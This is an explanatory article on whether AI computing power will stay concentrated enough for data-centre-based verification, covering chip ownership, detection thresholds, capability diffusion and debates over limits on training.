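# Will computing power for AI stay concentrated enough to verify?

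## What data-centre verification relies on

Data-centre-based verification means checking compliance with AI rules by finding, registering and monitoring the facilities where AI chips run. Researchers have proposed it for domestic regulation and for agreements between rival states. The proposals rely on the fact that, in the mid-2020s, building a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) takes many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, which only a few organisations can afford. The facilities, their owners and their suppliers therefore form a verification chokepoint, a small group on which all powerful AI depends and through which inspectors can check it.

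Many monitoring proposals assume that frontier training makes economic sense only in large facilities run by a handful of big companies, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI. That assumption may not last, and the essay warns that if it breaks, regulation "might be left scrambling to catch up".

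### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Analysts measure it as a total of operations or as a stock of chips. They give the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

The stock of AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips by comparing their peak speed at low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ. Developers wire thousands of chips together into a cluster, which works as a single machine. They usually keep a cluster in one place because chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly,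 and distance makes the exchange slower and more expensive.

Current AI models are networks of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to compute a prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how every parameter should change. A pre-training run therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations (FLOP). Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and then only that part counts. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and training one with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

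Further training stages follow, and then inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. Training and inference can use the same chips in the same building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A full data centre therefore does not prove that anyone is training a frontier model in it.

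### Why compute attracted regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) gave the case for compute as a point of control its standard form by comparing compute with the other inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone who holds them can copy and pass on, while chips are physical objects. The paper derives four properties of compute from this difference and from the way the industry makes chips.

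Compute is detectable, since large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a big building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller or a government can prevent someone from getting a chip, which is far harder to do with a file. It is quantifiable, because an auditor can count chips and knows how fast each one runs. Its supply is concentrated, because a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* later repeated these four properties and listed a fifth before them, that compute is necessary, noting that the amount used to train frontier systems had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

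These properties depend on scale to different degrees. A government can deny a buyer one chip or ten thousand, and an auditor with access can count either. Supply concentration does not depend on the size or location of a run. Detection from outside, however, works only on large sites. So if AI computation spreads to smaller sites, detectability is lost first, and control over supply could last for years longer.

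None of the four is about how capable a model a given amount of compute will yield. The link between compute and capability is a separate premise, and Sastry and colleagues knew it was the weaker one. They listed several limits of their approach, including progress in algorithms and hardware, narrow models that are dangerous although they need little compute, and the incentive to evade. They also deliberately left a gap by recommending that governance exclude small-scale compute altogether, partly to protect privacy. That was sensible for as long as small-scale compute could not produce frontier capability.

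### Find, register, check

In practice the work comes down to three steps: find the site, register it, and check what it runs.

Finding data centres is the step with the best public record. For *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI started with company announcements, news and third-party databases, then studied each site using satellite images, building permits and sometimes drone or thermal pictures. When it did not know which chips a site held, it estimated the power of the computing hardware from the cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

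That is good accuracy for outsiders without a right of entry, but coverage is weaker. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, by September 2026 the tracking covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI started with the largest facilities and thinks it unlikely that many bigger ones remain undiscovered, so most of the missing 56% is presumably in smaller sites or in unmapped parts of larger ones. It also acknowledges that it may have missed a large facility outside the United States, and a government that wanted to hide one would not publish the permits.

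Registration makes a building that outsiders have spotted a declared facility with a known operator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version run through compute providers, the firms that rent out chips. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm the notification before granting access to its machines. The board notes that developers could avoid this by renting capacity in a country outside the scheme.

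For the last step, an inspector needs some view of the computation itself. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that declared uses of compute are what the operator claims and that no undeclared uses exist, whether in the spare hours of known data centres, in hidden data centres, or in "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". The evidence could come from features built into chips, devices attached to them, or data-centre staff, though Baker and colleagues note that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these tools.

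Their analysis covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months at a time. They did not try to offer assurance below that scale.

### Three kinds of concentration

People who call AI compute "concentrated" may mean that a training run happens in one place, that few owners hold the chips, or that few firms make them. Each of these can change without the others. For example, a company can split a training run among five of its own campuses without changing who owns the chips.

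Epoch AI's estimates suggest that no single location holds more than a small share of the world's AI computing power. In December 2025 it counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide and put the largest data centre at some 300,000, under 2% of the total. It now estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, and its *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site of that name, which SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 1.11 million in August 2026. That is 5.5% of the end-2025 total, but this overstates the site's share because the world's stock kept growing in 2026. If the stock kept growing at the 2025 pace, when it tripled by a separate Epoch AI estimate, it would have reached about 40 million by August, and Colossus 2 would hold closer to 3%.

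Even the largest site holds only a few per cent of the world's AI chips, and that share shows no strong trend. The capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, close to the growth rate of the whole stock, though this estimate has a wide margin of error because it rests on ten data points. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Location has helped verification so far because a frontier training run fits inside one campus or a few, and not many campuses are that large. The largest site's share of the world's chips instead measures how much capacity exists elsewhere.

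Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Their share rose while the total stock grew several times over.

Owners and users are different groups, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide (Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the medians add up to 6.1 million, or about 30% of all the chips sold by then. An inspector working with the five largest owners would reach more than twice as much compute as one working with the five leading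 developers. Owners also have records of who rented which chips and for how long. But a developer may rent from several owners. OpenAI gets its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, so no single owner can see all of its computing.

The remaining 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, some AI developers and others. The figures for this group are the least certain. Epoch AI's count of Chinese compute leaves out smuggled chips, which a verifier would most want to know about.

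Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Design is somewhat less concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of AI compute. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the capacity those five shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google's share works out at about 22% and Huawei's at 3%.

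Control at the factory works only on chips that have not yet been made, and more than 20 million H100-equivalents had already left the factories by the end of 2025. Fast growth makes this less of a problem. If the stock tripled in 2025, about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If that growth continued, a registry that recorded each new chip as it left the factory would cover most of the world's compute within a year or two.

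### Chips and megawatts

A training run has to be large before outsiders can see it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, needs about 29,000 H100 chips working for a hundred days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision long common in training. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation uses an assumed 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. At that rate, one chip delivers about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds).

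Nvidia rates an H100 at roughly 700 watts, and a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips once servers, networking and cooling are included. That makes 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 40 megawatts for the site, and the total scales in proportion to the number of chips.

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |
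| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW |

Forty megawatts is about what 30,000 American homes use. A site of that size needs its own substation, rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, permits, and a contract with a power company, all of which leave traces that outsiders can look for. The 290 chips of the smaller run fit into about 36 standard eight-chip servers, which take up one room. They draw 0.4 megawatts, as much as a large office building, so the site would not stand out in satellite images or seem unusual to a power company.

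Even the larger run is harder to spot than this contrast suggests. Epoch AI generally includes only sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, and says smaller ones are harder to find. Electricity use alone is also ambiguous, because climate models and other scientific computing draw power in much the same way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

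A developer who wanted to stay small could also train for longer and use 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100's peak is 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run lasts 300 days instead of 100 and achieves 30% of that peak, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 6,500 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, which has newer chips, needs about 0.85 kilowatts of hardware power for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the run would draw about 5.5 megawatts before cooling. But it would take most of a year, and the model could be out of date by the time it was finished. A company in a commercial race would be unlikely to accept that, but a government with other reasons for building the model might.

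At the opposite extreme, a large site can hide a run among its other work. Colossus 2 could complete the 10²⁶ run in under three days, or spread it over 100 days using less than 3% of its chips. The site's location is well known, but only a check on its workload would reveal a run of this size. A verifier who monitored only the five largest owners would also miss the capacity held by everyone else, about 5.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In principle, that capacity could support 200 such runs at once, though this is an upper limit because most of the chips are busy with other work and many are scattered.

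### Thresholds in force and the politics of 2026

Some laws set compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for frontier developers at 10²⁶ FLOP.

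On the arithmetic above, a developer can cross the European line with 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts, well below what Epoch AI's researchers can reliably find from outside. The Californian line is near the limit of what they can detect. Both laws count the operations in a run, which no camera can observe. Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used that measure. It required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Regulators still rely on developers to report the number of operations truthfully. Ansari reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that none had an independent technical means to confirm a reported figure or detect a run that a developer had failed to report.

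Self-reporting became a more pressing weakness in 2026. In July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" made the speed of AI development a public issue, and in September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. A limit agreed between the two countries would need more than each side's own reports, because, as Baker and colleagues argue, a state has little reason to hold back its own AI if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same.

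## The case that frontier AI will stay in large facilities

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve every year, so a capability that once took a giant data centre eventually fits in a small one. Some researchers argue that this does not defeat schemes that monitor only large data centres, because cheaper training helps large developers too, and whoever can spend the most will keep reaching new capabilities first.

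### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a formal model of this argument. The paper starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

In the model by Pilz and colleagues, a developer who invests i dollars gets a compute budget of b = H(i) operations, where H is the price performance of hardware. Training with that budget produces a performance of p = A(b), where A is algorithmic efficiency and p is something measurable, such as a model's error in predicting text. Combining the two equations gives p = A(H(i)), or E(i) for short, which they call compute investment efficiency. Because H and A both improve, the same investment yields better performance each year, so Eₜ₊₁(i) > Eₜ(i).

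This improvement has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance over time. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capabilities, which are tasks that a model can do in the real world, such as solving coding problems. A capability appears, sometimes abruptly, when performance passes some level.

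Suppose a large developer spends $1 billion on a training run every year, a small one spends $10 million, and compute efficiency rises fourfold a year. In year 0, reaching capability X takes a $1 billion run.

| Year | Cost of reaching X | Large developer's run, at year-0 prices | Small developer's run, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 | $250 million | $4 billion | $40 million |
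| 2 | $63 million | $16 billion | $160 million |
| 3 | $16 million | $64 billion | $640 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $256 billion | $2.6 billion |

The second column shows the access effect, and the last two show the performance effect. The small developer reaches X after about 3.3 years (log 100 / log 4), and by then the large one is training models that would have cost $100 billion at the start. The delay depends on the ratio of the two budgets and on how fast efficiency improves. With a tenfold gap in budgets, it would be 1.7 years.

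The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three. The leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some discoveries secret, which widens the gap. If the large developer in the example also raised its spending 3.5-fold a year, its lead in computation would grow from a hundredfold to about 6,000-fold by the time the small one reached X. But a capability spreads at once, whatever it cost to train, if a leader publishes the model's learned parameters for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model) or if someone steals them.

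### Growth in training compute and spending

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about 145,000 H100s and 200 megawatts for a hundred days.

The money for large AI facilities comes mostly from companies that already own most of the world's AI chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies' forecasts for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, though not all of it goes to AI. Spending by AI developers that rent their chips is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that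 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter and that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. In the same data, the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Both results fit Pilz and colleagues' model, since older capabilities came to need far less compute while the newest ones still required very large training runs.

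### Why better ideas may not make up for less compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could get ahead with better methods. The gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A new method helps a smaller company catch up only if it benefits that company more than it benefits the leaders.

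Discovering new methods takes compute. Most of the laboratories' compute spending goes to experiments, such as testing whether a technique that works in a small model still works in a large one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that some innovations take few operations in total but need a lot of hardware at once, so a developer with few chips cannot compensate by running the experiment for longer. Developers with large budgets may also gain more from new algorithms than those with small ones, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes.

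Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it, and it can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But a company that learns a rival's method on the day of release still has to train its own model, which may take three months, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. Epoch AI thinks that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps smaller companies most. It may reduce the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and Epoch AI calls its evidence limited.

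Low-communication training methods let distant machines train one model while exchanging little data. Volunteers could use them to pool their computers, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that large cloud companies can adopt any method that works and apply it to far more chips. The methods change how developers can arrange their compute without reducing how much they need. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

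This is a good argument that a few owners will keep the lead, but a weaker one that AI will stay in large buildings, because Kryś and colleagues also expect those owners to spread their runs over several sites as power becomes scarce. That would hinder detection from outside more than it would hinder inspections done with the owners' cooperation.

### Time to prepare

If new capabilities appear first at a few large developers, governments know where to look for them. Pilz and colleagues want those developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results, and governments to oversee the largest clusters. They claim only that this oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

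In the 2025 version of the paper, Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Society can use this period to build defences. If a new model can help design pathogens, for example, a government could tighten the screening of DNA orders before weaker developers catch up. If the model can find flaws in software, its developer could help fix them first. Leading developers can also run many more copies of their models than an attacker can, which gives the defence an advantage even when the models are similar. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that governments may sometimes want to lengthen this period by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

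Inspectors at the largest developers would therefore see each new capability when it first appeared, but they would gradually lose control over older ones. Whether that is enough for verification depends on how long the critical period lasts and whether a defence exists.

The 3.3 years in the example above is probably an overestimate, because real followers raise their budgets, copy methods and learn from stronger models' outputs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Defence may also be impossible in some fields. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a modest model. Even a much better protein predictor might not find a cure for it. Some dangerous tools may also never need a large training run. An early version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth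 of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3.

### Whether more compute keeps buying an advantage

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders' advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. For example, extra training no longer helps much with reading handwritten digits, because classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' advantage will similarly shrink for language models in general. They call a model trained on a small fixed budget "meek" and compare it with one whose budget keeps growing.

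The calculation uses a published formula for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text: L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7. C is effective compute, the number of operations (FLOP) adjusted for better algorithms, and no amount of it brings the loss below 1.7. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.

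On these figures, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. Returns to compute diminish so fast that even exponential growth in spending cannot preserve the gap. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that this holds for models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, since those models can go beyond imitating human text. They also compared actual models, using parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute. The gap there looked constant or growing, but the evidence was inconclusive.

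A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the earlier paper, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, but may last on a measure without one. Under mild conditions, the gap on an unlimited measure closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

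The length of task a model can complete has no upper limit. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. They differ by less than one percentage point, but the first has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task and the second has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. Someone who needs long projects done without supervision would pay a lot for the better model, though a user who checks every step would hardly notice the difference.

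Many dangers arise when a model reaches a fixed level of capability. Once it can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, for example, further improvement adds less to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if progress continues, many developers on fixed budgets may eventually reach such a threshold, however far ahead the leaders are. Other dangers, such as an attacker's ability to adapt to an active defender, depend on relative strength, so a lasting lead still protects people from them. Monitoring large facilities is therefore better suited to enforcing a rule about the most capable systems than a permanent ban on one particular capability.

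### Limits of money, chips and power

Even on measures without an upper limit, the leaders pull further ahead only while their spending grows faster than everyone else's. By late 2026 investors had begun to doubt that this could continue. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reported slower growth in the advertising and retail businesses that pay for much of the construction, and a one-day fall of nearly $500 billion in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

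The concern comes from falling free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at a surplus of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and a deficit of $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

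Spending is still forecast to grow. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America expects the large cloud companies' capital spending to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027. That is about 1.6 times the four companies' 2026 forecast, so growth would be slower than the recent 84% even if the bank counted the same four. The bank also expects them to spend about $163 billion more than they take in, which they would have to cover from savings, new shares or debt. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

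Chip supply sets a tighter limit. If spending grows by 84% a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, new computing power grows about 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI measures in chip sales. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown twice as fast. Developers can sustain that for a while by training for longer, devoting more of their chips to a single run, or taking a larger share of the world's supply. But the five leading developers had about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and if they doubled their share every year, they would have all of it in under two years. Epoch AI expects that top laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total chip production.

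Power is a further constraint. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, in three years it will rise from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 6 × 10²⁸. A hundred-day run of that size on H100s would draw 25 gigawatts. Newer chips and longer runs would reduce this, but Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more for the largest runs by 2030. Even 5 gigawatts is hard to supply at one location. Construction delays are also a constraint. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

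### If spending stops growing

A plateau in the leaders' spending would not immediately erase their advantage. At Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, each year of rising spending adds about eleven months to the time a developer on a fixed budget needs to match the newest model. After a plateau, that delay would stop growing, but it would not shrink until followers raised their budgets or performance neared a ceiling. Effective compute at the frontier would then grow about fourfold a year instead of fourteenfold.

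The compute needed for a given capability would still fall over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP and a 40-megawatt site today would take 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.4 megawatts in a little over four years. This decline could also slow if new methods depend on ever larger experiments, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. Dangerous capabilities would then spread more slowly, and monitoring large sites would stay useful for longer.

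An international limit on training would deliberately stop the leading developers from advancing. Pilz and colleagues' argument depends on that advance continuing, and they note that the gap could narrow if large developers put safety before new capabilities. If the large developer in the example agreed to stop at capability X, the small one would reach X after 3.3 years with a run costing a hundredth as much. To keep enforcing the limit, inspectors would have to lower the compute threshold every year and monitor ever smaller sites.

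## The case that large facilities will stop being a reliable checkpoint

If inspectors have to lower a threshold every year, they will eventually be looking for training runs too small to find. People who doubt that large facilities can stay a useful checkpoint start from this problem. They can accept that the best-funded developers will keep their lead, but they argue that the lead makes no difference for some dangers, because those dangers begin at a fixed level of capability and do not go away when someone else builds a better model.

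### A danger that starts at a fixed level

The argument has four premises:

1. Some serious harms become possible once a model reaches a fixed level of capability.
2. The compute needed to reach any fixed level falls every year.
3. Inspectors can find and check only training runs above a certain size.
4. Once a small run is enough, somebody will cause the harm, and no defence will stop it.

If all four hold, a person or a government will eventually be able to build a dangerous model somewhere inspectors don't check and do serious harm with it, no matter how good the best models are by then.

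Let C₀ be the compute used by the first training run to reach the dangerous level, Cᵥ the compute of the smallest run that inspectors can detect, and g the factor by which the compute needed to reach that level falls each year. Runs too small to detect can reach the dangerous level log(C₀/Cᵥ) / log g years after the first run does. This time does not depend on the size of the leading developers' newest runs.

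Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors can see every run above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Closing Window* cites rates at which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, new runs that reach this capability would stay visible for 3.6 years, and at the fastest, for just under one year. If inspectors could detect runs a tenth as large, they would gain 2.1 years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

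Few people dispute that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Sastry and colleagues themselves wrote, in a passage that Ansari quotes, that cheaper training makes AI "somewhat less governable" each year. The pace of the decline is more open to question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute leads to better algorithms. If so, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the compute needed for older capabilities would fall more slowly. Other researchers might reasonably make a different assumption.

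Critics can also attack the other premises. The first does not cover dangers that depend on relative strength. Supporters of a chip registry, which records who holds each AI chip and where, deny that inspectors must miss small runs, since a registry can include the chips in small sites. People who rely on defence reject only the last premise. The premise about size could also be too optimistic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could spread even a frontier-scale run over hardware that never forms a large facility.

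### Limits that come early and start low

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, reasons in much the same way and concludes that limits must come soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

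They think inspectors could enforce a halt today, while AI chips are expensive and specialised, but expect delay to make enforcement harder. AI systems may start to speed up AI research, chips will spread to more owners, and the bottlenecks in chip supply may loosen.

Some of the inspectors' tools are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls on their use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the example above, inspectors could no longer see the dangerous capability after 3.6 years, even at the slowest rate. Ansari adds that such controls depend on a handful of firms making all the advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to change that. Experts disagree about how far behind China is. China's progress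 would matter less under a treaty it had joined, because inspectors could then count chips at its factories too.

MIRI's team wants the limits to start low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. Its draft would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic used for the larger runs, a run of R1's size would need about 1,200 H100s and 1.6 megawatts for a hundred days, and outsiders would struggle to notice a site that small.

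The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise a fixed limit would allow more capable AI every year. This restriction is meant to make the second premise false by law. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think a partial agreement would gain little time. By their estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began, and if both countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

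A rival plan is to let the leaders continue and give defenders the best models first, so that they can prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. The capability would still become cheap, but it would do much less harm.

MIRI's team replies that nobody knows how to align very advanced AI with human values, so a defender powerful enough to contain a hostile superintelligence could be just as dangerous. This reply is strong for superintelligence but much weaker for attacks on software, where a model that people can already control may be good enough to help the defence.

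An agreement that stopped large training runs would undermine the rival plan by keeping defenders' tools at their current level, although defenders could use the time to repair more systems. The frontier may slow even without an agreement. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* predicts that investors will wait for returns from each expansion before building more, and that larger projects will take longer to turn into products. So far, the big technology companies' capital spending shows little sign of such caution.

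### Drawing a line around AI computing

Rules for small sites affect many more people than rules for a few giant data centres. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks any effective control on AI would be this broad. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), later published as *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that "AI" is a loose name for applications of ordinary computing. These applications grew out of improvements in devices, networks, data and software together, and he finds no clear line between them and the rest of computing. He concludes that a government that wanted to control AI would have to control chips, cloud companies, the internet, data and software, which would take an extraordinary concentration of power.

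The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from the institute Mueller directs, applies this to the AI developer Anthropic's call in June for the option of a pause. It reprints his earlier warning that a working pause would mean "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". It also cites a precedent, in which the American government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. But encryption is software, so it is a better precedent for a ban on publishing algorithms or models than for a registry of chips.

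Very few chips would need to be in such a registry. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance*, high-end AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced, or 0.00026%. Inspectors could check all of them without looking at anyone's phone or laptop. The figure understates the importance of AI chips, since it counts the simplest chips in household appliances equally with an H100, but it does show that compute governance need not cover computing in general.

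Mueller's side can reply that the line between AI chips and other chips may shift. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) recounts that graphics chips were a product for video games until researchers in the 2000s found that they were good at training neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a system that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two such cores and four graphics chips. If it became possible to train a dangerous capability on ordinary hardware, inspectors would have to monitor that hardware or give up on preventing such training. MIRI's draft already requires monitoring wherever more than 16 H100-equivalents are together. That is about two standard servers, which cost some $500,000 in 2025, and universities and medium-sized companies own equipment on that scale.

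The low share of AI chips is a good answer to Mueller as long as dangerous training needs large amounts of specialised hardware. Ansari, who calls Mueller's the strongest sceptical position in the literature, thinks that if training keeps spreading across many sites, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs.

Mueller's other objection applies to sites of any size. He doubts that the United States, China, Russia and others would trust one another enough to stop, or let rivals inspect their most advanced technology. If a powerful state cheated, he sees no way for the others to force it to comply, even if they could reliably detect the cheating. The Internet Governance Project draws on its own attempt to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, where the obstacle was getting rival states to commit rather than working out what the body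 should do. That experience is relevant, but better inspections would remove at least one reason for refusing to commit, the fear that a rival will cheat undetected.

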